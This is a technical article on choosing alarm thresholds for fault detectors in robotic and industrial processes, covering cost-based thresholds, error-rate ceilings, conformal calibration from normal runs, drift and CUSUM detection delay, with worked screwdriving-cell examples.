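If a missed fault costs 4,000 euros, the less sensitive setting, A, is cheaper overall, even though a missed fault costs 100 times as much as a false stop. Moving from A to B adds about 40 false stops, which cost 1,600 euros, and prevents 0.16 missed faults, which would have cost 640 euros. If a missed fault costs 40,000 euros, preventing the same 0.16 faults saves 6,400 euros, and B is cheaper.

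Comparing slopes gives the same result. From A to B, the detection rate rises by 8 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 4, a slope of 2. At the lower price for a missed fault, the required slope is 499 × 40/4,000, or about 5, so A is the better setting. At the higher price, the required slope is about 0.5, so B is better.

About 0.4% of the alarms that only B raises are real, so they are worth raising when the threshold is 0.1%, as it is at 40,000 euros, but not when it is 1%. B's overall precision could mislead someone here because it is about 4%, which is above the 1% threshold, but it includes the faults that A also catches.

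A high cost ratio is therefore a weak reason to choose a sensitive detector. Normal cycles outnumber faulty ones by 499 to 1, which more than offsets a cost ratio of 100. If faults were ten times as common, at 1 cycle in 50, B would be cheaper even at 4,000 euros per missed fault. The two settings break even at about 1 in 200. At the original price and frequency, B would also be cheaper than A if it raised false alarms on only 2% of normal cycles, since it would then cost about 960 euros a shift.

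In tests across eight scenarios, Howe and colleagues' cost-based design cut the average cost by 59% compared with systems built for accuracy, while accuracy fell by 1.25%. They used costs to train the model as well as to set the threshold, so the threshold accounts for only part of the saving.

### Choosing the threshold on held-out records

Few plants have calibrated probabilities or a precise ROC curve. They can instead take recorded cycles with known outcomes, add up what each possible threshold would have cost, and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. The model must not have seen these cycles in training, because a model usually separates familiar faults better than new ones. Its scores don't need to be calibrated as long as they generally rank faulty cycles above normal ones.

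In *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (2018), Teinemaa, Tax and colleagues developed a cost model for setting the alarm threshold in office processes such as loan applications, where an alarm prompts an employee to act before a case goes wrong. The model has four quantities: the cost of intervening (*c*<sub>in</sub>), the loss from an undesired outcome (*c*<sub>out</sub>), the extra cost of an unnecessary intervention (*c*<sub>com</sub>), and the share of the loss that an intervention prevents (*e*).

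| | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | *c*<sub>in</sub> + (1 − *e*)*c*<sub>out</sub> | *c*<sub>in</sub> + *c*<sub>com</sub> |
| No alarm | *c*<sub>out</sub> | 0 |

Subtracting within each column gives the two costs used above, *C*<sub>miss</sub> = *ec*<sub>out</sub> − *c*<sub>in</sub> and *C*<sub>FA</sub> = *c*<sub>in</sub> + *c*<sub>com</sub>. An alarm can reduce the total cost only if *ec*<sub>out</sub> is greater than *c*<sub>in</sub>, that is, when the intervention prevents more loss than it costs.

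Suppose an uncaught fault in the cell does 5,050 euros of damage and a stop costs 40. If the stop prevents 80% of the damage, a missed fault costs 4,040 − 40 = 4,000 euros, as before. If the robot has usually done most of the damage by the time it stops, and the stop prevents only 20%, the figure falls to 970 euros and the cost ratio from 100 to 24. The fault is as destructive as ever, but the case for a sensitive threshold is much weaker. (Effectiveness often falls with delay, and the model allows for this.)

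Teinemaa and colleagues tested the method on four sets of real records covering loans, traffic fines and unemployment benefits. They trained models on earlier cases, chose the threshold on a separate group of those cases, and measured the cost on the most recent fifth. For losses between 1 and 20 times the cost of intervening, the chosen threshold did at least as well as never alarming, always alarming or using a 50% threshold, with one small exception for the traffic fines. Because the test used past cases, the effect of each intervention was calculated from the cost model, not observed. The method also assumes that every alarm leads to an intervention, which is doubtful in an office but realistic for a detector wired to a controller.

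Sheng and Ling's *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* also supports choosing the threshold from records. On nine of twelve datasets, this gave a lower cost than putting a decision tree's own probabilities into the theoretical rule. When two thresholds have the same cost, Sheng and Ling prefer the one with a wider range of low-cost thresholds around it, because a small error in placing it then does less harm. Such ranges can be very wide; in one of Teinemaa and colleagues' tests, every threshold from 0 to 0.4 had the same cost.

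The total cost of errors on the records can also be misleading if faults are more common there than in the cell. If settings A and B kept their rates on 1,000 cycles with 30.5% faults, as in Leporowski and colleagues' data, and each missed fault cost 4,000 euros, A's errors would cost about 122,000 euros and B's about 26,000. Anyone choosing on that total would pick B, which costs nearly twice as much as A in the cell. Measuring *D* and *F* on the records and putting the cell's own fault frequency into the cost formula avoids this mistake.

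Thresholds chosen from small sets of records are unstable. Sportelli, Belcari and colleagues (2026), in *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images*, divided 799 images into training, validation and test sets in five different ways. For their best method, the best threshold on the validation images ranged from 0.42 to 0.78. They were maximising balanced accuracy, the average of the two classes' success rates, but a minimum-cost threshold chosen from so few images would probably vary too. They advise resetting the threshold using batches that represent real production.

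### A ceiling on one error

Setting the threshold this way requires assigning a cost to a missed fault, which engineers may refuse to do when the fault can injure someone. Li, Tong and Li (2020), in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*, consider it ethically impossible to put a cost on telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. The alternative, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, is to limit the rate of the more serious error and then make the other as rare as possible.

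A plant might require the cell to miss no more than 2% of faults, which would rule out setting A but allow setting B. Some engineers limit false alarms instead. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) compares process-plant detectors by their detection rate under a stated false-alarm ceiling. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a ceiling of 0.1% allows about three false alarms a day and a ceiling of 1% allows about 29.

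There is more to the case for ceilings than reluctance to price an injury. Minimising expected cost gives little protection against rare faults. If only 1 cycle in 10,000 were faulty, at 4,000 euros per missed fault, the cheapest choice would be to switch the detector off: setting A would cost about 440 euros per 10,000 × 0.1 cycles, against 400 with no detector. A person standing beside the robot when the fault occurs gains nothing from that saving. A ceiling on the missed-fault rate also holds whatever the fault frequency is, so a poor estimate of the frequency cannot loosen it. (The same property means that the ceiling does not tighten if faults become more common, although more people may then be hurt.)

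Meeting the 2% ceiling on missed faults adds about 40 false stops per shift, at a cost of 1,600 euros. A 1% ceiling could cost far more. If the detector could do no better than stop further cycles at random once it had reached setting B, it would have to stop about 52% of normal cycles to detect 99% of faults. Compared with setting B, this would add about 470 false stops per shift and catch one more fault every 50 shifts.

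The main reply to the case for ceilings is that a ceiling sets a price anyway. To minimise *F* while keeping 1 − *D* below a ceiling, a mathematician adds a penalty *λ* for each unit of missed-fault rate and minimises *F* + *λ*(1 − *D*), adjusting *λ* until the result just meets the ceiling. This has the same form as the expected cost, with

*C*<sub>miss</sub>/*C*<sub>FA</sub> = *λ*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

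Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, use this correspondence to solve multi-class problems that put a ceiling on error rates. Li and colleagues note that the two approaches lead to the same optimal classifier given perfect knowledge of the data.

In the cell, choosing B over A implies that a missed fault costs at least 10,000 euros. In a second cell with the same detector and hazard but a tenth as many faults, the same 2% ceiling implies a cost of at least 100,000 euros. Applying one ceiling to both cells therefore means valuing the same injury ten times as highly in the second. Where people can be hurt, a ceiling is still a sensible safeguard against underestimating the cost of a missed fault, but the plant should calculate the cost the ceiling implies and be prepared to defend that figure.

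A limit on the error rate that holds on the records may also be exceeded in operation. In simulations, Li and colleagues tuned classifiers until the serious error occurred in at most 10% of the relevant evaluation cases, then measured the true rate on a very large new sample. For nine of the twelve combinations of method and data, the true rate exceeded 10% in 19.5% to 82.5% of repetitions. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, finds that classifiers fitted to detect 95% of cases also fall short, and attributes this to the fitting favouring whatever happened to work well on the training data. Huang's correction estimates the resulting bias from repeated half-samples and shifts the threshold to compensate.

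Li and colleagues also describe a stricter method that sets the threshold using faults held out of training. If the threshold is just below the lowest score among *m* such faults, the probability that the true missed-fault rate exceeds a ceiling *α* is at most (1 − *α*)<sup>*m*</sup>. To be 95% sure that the missed-fault rate is no more than 2%, the method needs 149 held-out faults, which would take the cell about 75 shifts to produce.

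### When the costs are uncertain

An engineer who cannot give an exact cost ratio can often say whether it is closer to 50 or 5,000, which may be enough to choose an option. The engineer can calculate the cost of each option over a range of ratios and find the ratios at which the cheapest option changes.

| Missed-fault cost divided by false-stop cost | Cheapest option for the cell |
|---|---|
| Below about 5.5 | No detector |
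| 5.5 to 250 | Setting A |
| 250 to 23,700 | Setting B |
| Above 23,700 | Stop and check every cycle |

If everyone agrees that the ratio lies between 300 and 3,000, they don't need to argue about its exact value, because B is the better choice throughout that range. A range of 100 to 1,000 includes 250, where the better choice changes from A to B, so comparing the cost of each possible mistake helps to decide. Choosing B when the ratio is really 100 wastes about 960 euros a shift, while choosing A when it is really 1,000 wastes about 4,800. Flores and colleagues likewise recommend judging a classifier over a range of plausible costs when no single value is certain.

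Wang, Li and Shi (2026), in *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, carried out such a sweep for detectors that learn from one bearing's failure and then monitor another. Their new detector caught 71.0% of faulty windows with almost no false alarms. The closest competing detector caught 74.4% but raised more false alarms, and the two had nearly equal F1 scores. The new detector had the lower cost unless a missed window cost more than about 1.9 times as much as a false alarm. Against another detector, the break-even ratio was about 2.9.

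Those figures apply to test data in which about two thirds of the windows were faulty. If both detectors kept the same rates on a machine with 1 faulty window in 500, the first change would move from 1.9 to about 1,900. A sweep over costs therefore needs a realistic fault frequency, and if that frequency is uncertain, it is worth varying too. Wang and colleagues also warn that counting windows simplifies the real costs, which depend on when the first alarm comes and whether repeated alarms during one fault add any cost.

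Costs can also vary from fault to fault. If the detector catches cheap and expensive faults equally well, only the average cost matters. Suppose nine missed faults in ten cost the cell 1,000 euros each and the tenth costs 100,000. The average is 10,900 euros, just enough to favour setting B, although A would be better for nine faults in ten. But if B's extra detections are mostly cheap faults, the average overstates what they are worth. The engineer then has to calculate the expected cost of each kind of fault from its own frequency, detection rate and cost, and add up the results.

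## Setting the threshold when few faults have been recorded

The cost formula requires a false-alarm rate and a detection rate, but most plants can measure only the false-alarm rate well. An average shift in the screwdriving cell produces 998 normal cycles and 2 faulty ones, which engineers have to find before they can learn from them. According to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), researchers in visual inspection have too few recorded faults for a validation set, the separate images they would normally use to tune a detector.

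Fault records also cover only the kinds of fault that have already occurred. Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg (2021), in *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation*, note that a power grid can suffer sensor failures, generator failures and attacks, and that operators often don't know which will occur or what share of them a given threshold would catch. Umsonst and colleagues therefore look for the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms acceptable, and take whatever detection rate it gives.

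An engineer in this position can still work out what share of faults the detector must catch to pay for itself. At 40 euros each, false alarms on 1% of normal cycles cost the cell about 400 euros a shift. With two faults a shift at 4,000 euros each, the detector must catch more than 5% of them to cover that cost. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, it must catch more than 25%.

### Taking the threshold from normal runs

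The usual method is to train the detector on some of the normal runs, score the rest, and set the threshold at a high quantile of those scores, so that only a small share exceed it. The simplest version uses the highest score as the threshold.

If the *n* calibration runs and the next normal run are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely, the probability that the next run exceeds that maximum is at most 1/(*n* + 1). This is because each of the *n* + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, and the next run raises a false alarm only if it has the highest score. Ties can only lower the probability. Twenty calibration runs therefore support a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and a guarantee of 0.1% requires 999. The bound holds for any detector, including one that cannot detect faults.

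*Using Visual Anomaly Detection for Task Execution Monitoring* (2021) describes a robot monitor that takes two of its thresholds from the largest errors in its 48 training runs. The bound on false alarms does not apply to these thresholds, because a model usually predicts its training runs better than new ones. The researchers had set aside six other normal runs, but these would have supported no bound tighter than 1 in 7.

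Conformal calibration extends the argument from the maximum to any rank. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain the standard version, which gives each new run a value

*r* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (*n* + 1).

If the system raises an alarm whenever *r* is at or below a ceiling *α*, a normal run triggers one with probability at most *α*. With 999 calibration runs, a 1% ceiling sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, and a 5% ceiling at the fiftieth-highest. The engineer can choose between these ceilings by weighing the costs of false alarms and missed faults, whereas under the maximum rule the operating point depends on how many runs the plant happened to record.

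Using the maximum calibration score as the threshold is also risky because a single fault in the calibration data can raise it. If 0.2% of cycles are faulty and nobody checks the data, 999 cycles will include at least one fault about 86% of the time. If that fault scores higher than every normal cycle, its score becomes the threshold, and the detector misses every fault that scores lower. If the threshold were the tenth-highest score instead, two such faults would only raise it from the tenth-highest normal score to the eighth-highest.

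### The guarantee for one particular plant

The 1/(*n* + 1) bound holds only on average over possible calibration sets, but a plant usually calibrates once and keeps the threshold. The experiments in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) show that average guarantees can fail for a large share of users, those with "unlucky" calibration sets. For a threshold at the maximum of *n* independent runs, the probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds *α* is at most (1 − *α*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 20 runs, the true rate has up to a 36% chance of exceeding 5% and up to a 12% chance of exceeding 10%.

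Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculates how many normal samples a plant needs to be 95% confident:

| False-alarm ceiling | Normal samples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, supporting a 2% ceiling on missed faults required 149 held-out faults, which the cell takes about 75 shifts to produce. It produces 299 normal cycles in less than half a shift.

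Deng also measured how such thresholds affect detection. He calibrated three detectors on each of three kinds of production image, using 150 normal images and a 10% ceiling on the false-alarm rate. Average false-alarm rates were between 4.8% and 6.8%. One detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.974 across all defect types but caught only 70.7% of the small point defects. Over three random divisions of the normal images, the share of small point defects caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%, while the area under the curve changed by about 0.006. The false-alarm rate was under control throughout, and an engineer without recorded defects could not have noticed the swings in detection.

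### Counting runs, windows and signals

A sensor that reports every second produces scores that resemble their neighbours, so 1,000 consecutive scores contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. Umsonst and colleagues used their formula to calculate that, for a target false-alarm rate of 5%, 2,180 independent scores should be enough to put the true rate between 4% and 6% with 95% probability. In their simulations, the true rate fell outside that range for fewer than 5% of the thresholds set from independent scores, but for 34% of those set from consecutive scores from a detector that accumulates evidence over time.

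Their remedy is to record more data than necessary and pick the calibration scores at random, so that few of them are close together in time. With about four hours of data from a laboratory heater, fewer than 5% of thresholds again missed the range. But the test scores came from the same few hours, so the experiment could not show whether the threshold would hold on another day.

For a robot task, the natural unit is the whole run. A run may contain thousands of overlapping windows, but taking the highest window score from each run gives one value to which the bound applies. The unit may need to be larger still, since even a thousand cycles with one screwdriver bit provide little information about the next bit. Deng advises calibrating by batch or tool state when images within each group resemble each other.

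Separate thresholds for several signals weaken the bound. Suppose a detector monitors *m* signals and alarms when any of them exceeds its own maximum over *n* runs. Including the next normal run, there are *n* + 1 runs, and at most *m* of them can contain a signal's highest value. The probability that the next run does so, and raises a false alarm, is therefore at most *m*/(*n* + 1). With 11 signals and 20 runs, the bound is 11/21, or 52%. The actual probability would be about 42% if the signals were independent, and lower if the same runs tended to be extreme on several signals.

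One solution is to combine the signals into a single score before calibrating, for example by scaling each error and taking the largest. The bound is then 1/(*n* + 1) again, provided the engineer fixes the scaling without using the calibration runs. Keeping 11 separate maxima with an overall bound of 1% would require 1,099 calibration runs.

### Three robot tasks at Fraunhofer IPK

Grambow and colleagues tested thresholds set from normal data alone on three tasks. The first was the screwing task described earlier. In the second, a robot plugged cables into electric stoves using a control policy learned from human demonstrations. In the third, another robot polished aluminium castings while regulating its contact force. They recorded 140 normal runs of screwing, 20 of cabling and 30 of polishing, plus 40 to 50 faulty runs of each task. Each signal's threshold was again its largest error on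 unseen normal windows.

The table compares the resulting F1 scores with those from a threshold chosen afterwards to suit each fault.

| Task | Fault | Area under ROC curve | F1, normal-only thresholds | F1, best threshold for that fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabling | Person pushes robot | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| | Misaligned plug | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| | Displaced target | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
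| | Wrong connector | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| | Missing plug | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Screwing | Missing screw | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| | Blocked hole | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| | Misaligned screwdriver | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| | Missing thread | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Polishing | Person pushes robot | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| | Rough surface | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| | Wrong sandpaper | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
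| | Displaced part | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| | Rigid obstacle | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The area under the curve was 0.96 or more for six of the nine cabling and screwing faults, but a high area did not guarantee a good threshold. When a person pushed the cabling robot, the detector ranked the faulty windows almost perfectly, yet the F1 score was only 0.54. Grambow and colleagues suspect false alarms. A better threshold gave an F1 score of 0.99, but finding it required recorded examples of that fault.

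False alarms are unsurprising given the number of runs. The cabling detector used 11 signals, so even if all 20 runs had been available for calibration, the upper bound on false alarms would have been 52% of runs. For screwing, with nine signals and 140 runs, it would have been about 6%.

The detector missed the subtler polishing faults because normal polishing varies so much. The contact force varied by 28 newtons in an average normal run, and by the same amount when the surface was too rough or the part was displaced. Areas below 0.5 mean that faulty windows tended to score lower than normal ones. The high F1 scores for these faults in the last column are therefore misleading. A threshold low enough to flag nearly everything can give a high F1 score if most of the test windows are faulty, and Grambow and colleagues suspect that F1 gave too little weight to false alarms.

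More training data did not always help. Across all the cabling faults, the area was 0.73 after training on two demonstrations, 0.86 after ten and 0.78 after all twenty. The drop may have occurred because the extra runs were more varied or of lower quality. This is one task and a small sample, but it suggests that a plant with few normal runs could set some aside for calibration with little loss in detection performance. The researchers also suggest varying the threshold with the stage of the task, since forces vary more in contact than in free motion.

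### Calibrating on a few dozen faults

A plant that has some recorded faults can calibrate on them too. Chen and Zeng (2026), in *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning*, do this for a classifier that gives each weld image a probability of being faulty. Their method has two steps:

1. Calibrate each class separately. "Faulty" remains a plausible label for a new image if its fault probability is not unusually low compared with those of known faulty welds, and "good" is treated the same way. If only one label is plausible, the system accepts it.
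2. If both labels or neither are plausible, choose the cheapest of three actions: pass the weld, reject it or ask a person to inspect it.

The costs come from a public welding competition. A missed fault costs 3,000, a false alarm 30, and an inspection 20 for a good weld or 41 for a faulty one. When the small costs of correct decisions are included, the second step passes a weld if the probability of a fault is below about 0.7%, rejects it if the probability is above about 41%, and asks for an inspection in between. If inspections cost ten times as much, they are never worthwhile, because rejecting a good weld costs less than inspecting it.

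Calibrating each class separately matters because the data contain about 45 good welds for every faulty one, so a single limit for both classes can look correct overall even if it handles most faulty welds badly. With the weaker of two classifiers, pooled calibration alone labelled only 7% of faulty welds as faulty and sent most of the others to an inspector, while class-conditional calibration labelled 87% as faulty.

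The weaker classifier detected 50% of faulty welds before any of these steps. The stronger one, trained with extra weight on faults, detected 91%. The table gives the average cost per image.

| Method | Weaker classifier | Weaker, inspections ×10 | Stronger classifier | Stronger, inspections ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 33.9 | 33.9 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Cost rule alone | 9.4 | 11.3 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
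| Class-conditional calibration alone | 8.0 | 15.6 | 5.9 | 17.5 |
| Pooled calibration, then cost rule | 9.4 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Class-conditional calibration, then cost rule | 9.2 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

Chen and Zeng's combination had the lowest cost only when the classifier was the weaker one and inspections were expensive. But it was always close to the best method, whereas each simpler method did badly in at least one case. The cost rule alone made the stronger classifier more expensive to use, because the extra weight on faults had improved its detection but distorted its probabilities.

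The conformal guarantee covers only the first step, as Chen and Zeng acknowledge, so it does not limit the final rate of missed faults. It is also coarse, because they used about half of their 49 faulty calibration images to set the limits, and with 25 images the ceiling cannot be below 1/26, or about 4%. With so few faults, results also depend on how the images are split. For the stronger classifier with expensive inspections, the cost of class-conditional calibration alone averaged 17.5 across 100 random splits, with a standard deviation of 9.2.

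### When normal operation changes

All these guarantees assume that future normal runs resemble the calibration runs. But a robot's starting position can shift slightly, and materials and parts can change. West and Deuse include 2,400 screwdriving cycles in which they varied the plastic of the upper housing and the settings used to mould it. They lowered the glass-fibre content from 30% to as little as 18% and raised the share of recycled material to as much as 100%. The screwdriving succeeded in 99.88% of cycles, but such changes may still alter the torque curve. A detector calibrated on the standard plastic could then stop the cell even when the screws were driven correctly.

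A plant might borrow a threshold for a completely new part from other parts. Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, show that each type of part then counts as one piece of evidence, however many images of it there are. Being 95% confident of a 5% ceiling on false alarms for a new type takes at least 59 independently chosen types, even if none of them produces a false alarm. A 20% ceiling takes at least 14. The study's image collections had 15 and 12 types, some of which were needed for other steps, and none of its 960 test configurations produced a usable threshold.

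They also calibrated on four normal images of the part itself, the minimum for a 20% ceiling on the false-alarm rate. After they added noise to the test images, the rate rose to 34% in one collection but stayed below the ceiling in the other.

A change in lighting can make the detector less accurate as well as making the threshold wrong. MVTec, a machine-vision company, publishes a dataset that shows the same scenes under regular and varied lighting. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that one detector's score for locating defects fell by 51.1% on the mixed-lighting images. *SPARC* (2026) cites another detector whose area under the ROC curve was 0.991 on a standard benchmark but 0.710 on one with changes in background, lighting and viewpoint. The two benchmarks contain different objects, which explains some of the gap, but comparisons within a benchmark also show substantial losses. Resetting the threshold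 after such a change can restore the false-alarm rate, but not the detector's ability to tell faulty parts from normal ones. *NFAD* (2026) instead proposes removing the effects of lighting and camera changes from the image features before scoring them.

Deng recommends considering recalibration after any change to the camera, lighting, tooling, material or process, but gives no fixed interval. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a way to give more weight to old calibration runs in which the new conditions were already present. This method cannot help with conditions that the old data never covered.

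They also describe a test for unnoticed changes. It starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it after each run by a factor such as 0.5/√*r*, where *r* is the conformal value defined above. Ordinary runs mostly shrink the product, while an *r* of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so three such runs in a row take it from 1 to 125. Under ideal conditions, the probability that the product ever reaches 100 without a real change is at most 1%. But a persistent fault also produces a series of low *r* values, so someone has to find the cause before recalibrating.

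Some detectors avoid recalibration by adjusting the threshold continuously. In *Improving Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Dynamic Threshold*, Aghaei Attar, Fabarisov and colleagues set the threshold at the average of the smoothed prediction errors plus 2 to 10 standard deviations, and adjust the multiplier as data arrive. On sensor data from a powered exoskeleton with artificial faults, this method had an F1 score of 84.7%, compared with 67.8% for a conventional threshold based on a normal distribution. They found the method particularly good at detecting gradual faults.

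That result may not carry over to slow wear. West and Deuse drove screws into the same plastic holes 25 times without introducing defects. About 18% of the 5,000 cycles failed, and failures became more common as the threads wore out. A threshold that follows recent data can rise with the wear until the detector treats a nearly stripped thread as normal.

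## Detection delay and the time between false alarms

The error rates so far are shares of windows, cycles or runs. An engineer running a machine also needs to know how many false alarms to expect in an hour and the detection delay, which is the time between the start of a fault and the alarm. Changes that reduce false alarms usually lengthen the detection delay.

### From windows to hours

The screwing robot in Grambow and colleagues' tests produces 500 windows a second, or 1.8 million an hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% per window would therefore mean false alarms in 180 windows an hour.

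The number of interruptions depends on how the alarming windows are grouped. Neighbouring windows share almost all their data, so one odd vibration can push dozens of them over the threshold. If alarming windows came in bursts of 30, the robot would have 6 separate false alarms an hour. A good run would contain 0.8 alarming windows on average. More than half of all good runs would contain a false alarm if these windows fell independently, but fewer than 3% would if they came in bursts of 30.

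For a machine that stops on an alarm, the practical measure is the number of separate false alarms per hour of normal operation. Dividing each hour into more windows does not reduce the hours of recording needed to measure this rate. If a detector raises no false alarms in *T* hours of normal operation, and false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, the true rate is below 3/*T* per hour with 95% confidence. Showing at that confidence level that a detector averages less than one false alarm per eight-hour shift therefore takes 24 hours of normal operation without a false alarm.

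### Adding up weak evidence

A large, sudden fault crosses almost any sensible threshold at once. A small, lasting one, such as a chipped screwdriver bit that slightly raises the torque, may never produce a single alarming reading. The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, handles such faults by adding up evidence over time. Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, set out the steps:

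1. For each new reading, work out how many times more likely it is under the fault than in normal operation, and take the natural logarithm. The result is positive if the reading looks more like the fault.
2. Add it to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero. Otherwise a long normal spell would build up a deficit that a new fault would first have to cancel.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen height *h*.

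With *f*<sub>0</sub> and *f*<sub>1</sub> for the probability densities of a reading in normal and faulty operation, the running total is

*Z*<sub>*n*</sub> = max(0, *Z*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + ln(*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>)/*f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>)).

If readings follow a normal distribution and the fault raises their average by one standard deviation, the logarithm is *x* − 0.5, where *x* is the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds the fault-free average. On average, a fault-free reading lowers the total by 0.5, and a reading taken during the fault raises it by 0.5.

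Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives a worked example with a smaller fault, a shift of just under half a standard deviation. This version subtracts 0.25 from each reading before adding it, and raises an alarm at about 5.6. The first four readings are 1.34, 0.45, −0.13 and −0.94. They take the total to 1.09, 1.29 and 0.90, and then back to zero. The fault starts at the eleventh reading, when the total happens to be 1.57. The next three readings, 2.09, 0.99 and 2.90, take the total to 3.40, 4.14 and 6.79, which raises the alarm. No reading reaches 3, the usual limit on charts that judge each reading separately, so such a chart would have missed the fault.

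### The price of fewer false alarms

Two standard results link the height *h* to the errors. The average number of samples before a false alarm is at least *e*<sup>*h*</sup>, and the average delay is about *h*/*D*. Here *D* is the average amount a faulty reading adds to the total, which statisticians call the information gained per sample. (This *D* is separate from the detection rate in earlier sections.)

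The first result holds because the likelihood ratio of a reading averages exactly 1 in normal operation, so the product of independent ratios also averages 1. A total begun at any given sample reaches *h* only if the product reaches *e*<sup>*h*</sup>, and the probability that this ever happens is therefore at most *e*<sup>−*h*</sup>. The second result holds because the total has to reach *h* and climbs by *D* per sample.

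*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, sets out his proof that the CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average detection delay when false alarms must be very rare.

For a shift of one standard deviation, *D* is 0.5. Making false alarms ten times rarer means raising *h* by ln 10, or 2.3, which adds 2.3/0.5 = 4.6 samples to the delay. SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999), part of a statistics manual, contains computed averages that put these approximations to the test:

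| Alarm height *h* | Samples between false alarms: at least *e*<sup>*h*</sup> | Computed | Samples to detect the fault: *h*/*D* | Computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55 | 335 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 148 | 931 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 403 | 2,553 | 12 | 12.4 |

The guaranteed interval between false alarms is very conservative, since the actual interval is about six times as long. The predicted trade-off between detection delay and false alarms is nearly right, though. Raising *h* from 4 to 6 makes false alarms 7.6 times rarer and adds 4 samples of delay, or about 4.5 samples for each tenfold reduction in false alarms.

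A threshold on single readings that also gave one false alarm every 931 samples would take about 52 samples to catch this fault, compared with 10.4 for the CUSUM. For a jump of four standard deviations, the single-reading threshold is faster, taking 1.2 samples on average compared with 2.0 for the same CUSUM. Bourazas notes that plants often run both kinds of chart together. The combination covers small and large faults, but it also produces the false alarms of both charts.

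A delay of 4.6 samples matters more when new information arrives slowly. If the detector produces one score per screw, the delay is four or five more screws. At 500 independent readings a second, it would be 9 milliseconds, but readings that close together are rarely independent. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM should average 200 samples between false alarms, but the average falls to 38 if each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. An engineer should therefore set *h* from recordings of normal operation rather than rely on the formula.

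### When the detector does not know what a fault looks like

The CUSUM needs the distribution of faulty readings, which a plant with few recorded faults doesn't have. The engineer can instead accumulate the anomaly score, subtracting a constant from each score. The constant must be large enough to make the total drift downwards in normal operation, but small enough for faults to push it up.

This works, but more slowly. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, proves that the average delay is then about the logarithm of the time between false alarms divided by *I*, the information the score captures per sample. *I* is never greater than *D*. Itkin tested monitors that check a language model's text for invented claims, one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The learned score captured only 1/4.5 of the available information. Recalibrating it could not recover the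 rest, because the loss came from the score's shape, not its scale.

In those tests, the theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens at a rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens. The learned detector caught fewer than a third of the cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. When Itkin included the misses, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Averaging over caught faults alone can understate the delay of a detector that catches only the easy ones, so test scores that reward early alarms need to count misses too.

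Flynn and Yoo's version of CUSUM compares pairs of new readings with pairs drawn from a store of normal data, and accumulates a measure of how different they are. In one simulated sequence where the readings became more variable, the ordinary CUSUM, which was given both distributions, raised its alarm after 12 samples. Their version, which was given only normal data, took 25. This is a single run, and the two alarm thresholds were not set to give the same false alarm rate, so it illustrates the delay added by not having the fault distribution but does not measure it.

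### Choosing the interval when delay costs money

Suppose a chipped bit in the screwdriving cell ruins a 20-euro housing on every cycle until someone replaces it. The bit chips once every 5,000 cycles, a false alarm costs 40 euros, and the fault shifts the score for each cycle by one standard deviation. (The prices and frequency are again invented.) Let *γ* be the average number of cycles between false alarms, *M* the average number between faults and *c* the cost of each cycle of delay. The expected cost per cycle is then approximately

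*C*<sub>FA</sub>/*γ* + (*c*/*M*) × (ln *γ*)/*D*.

The first term falls as *γ* grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval,

*γ* = *C*<sub>FA</sub>*DM*/*c*,

which here is 40 × 0.5 × 5,000/20 = 5,000 cycles, or one false alarm every five shifts.

| Cycles between false alarms | Average delay (cycles) | False alarms, euros per 5,000 cycles | Delay, euros per 5,000 cycles | Total |
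|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.4 | 400 | 249 | 649 |
| 5,000 | 17.0 | 40 | 341 | 381 |
| 50,000 | 21.6 | 4 | 433 | 437 |

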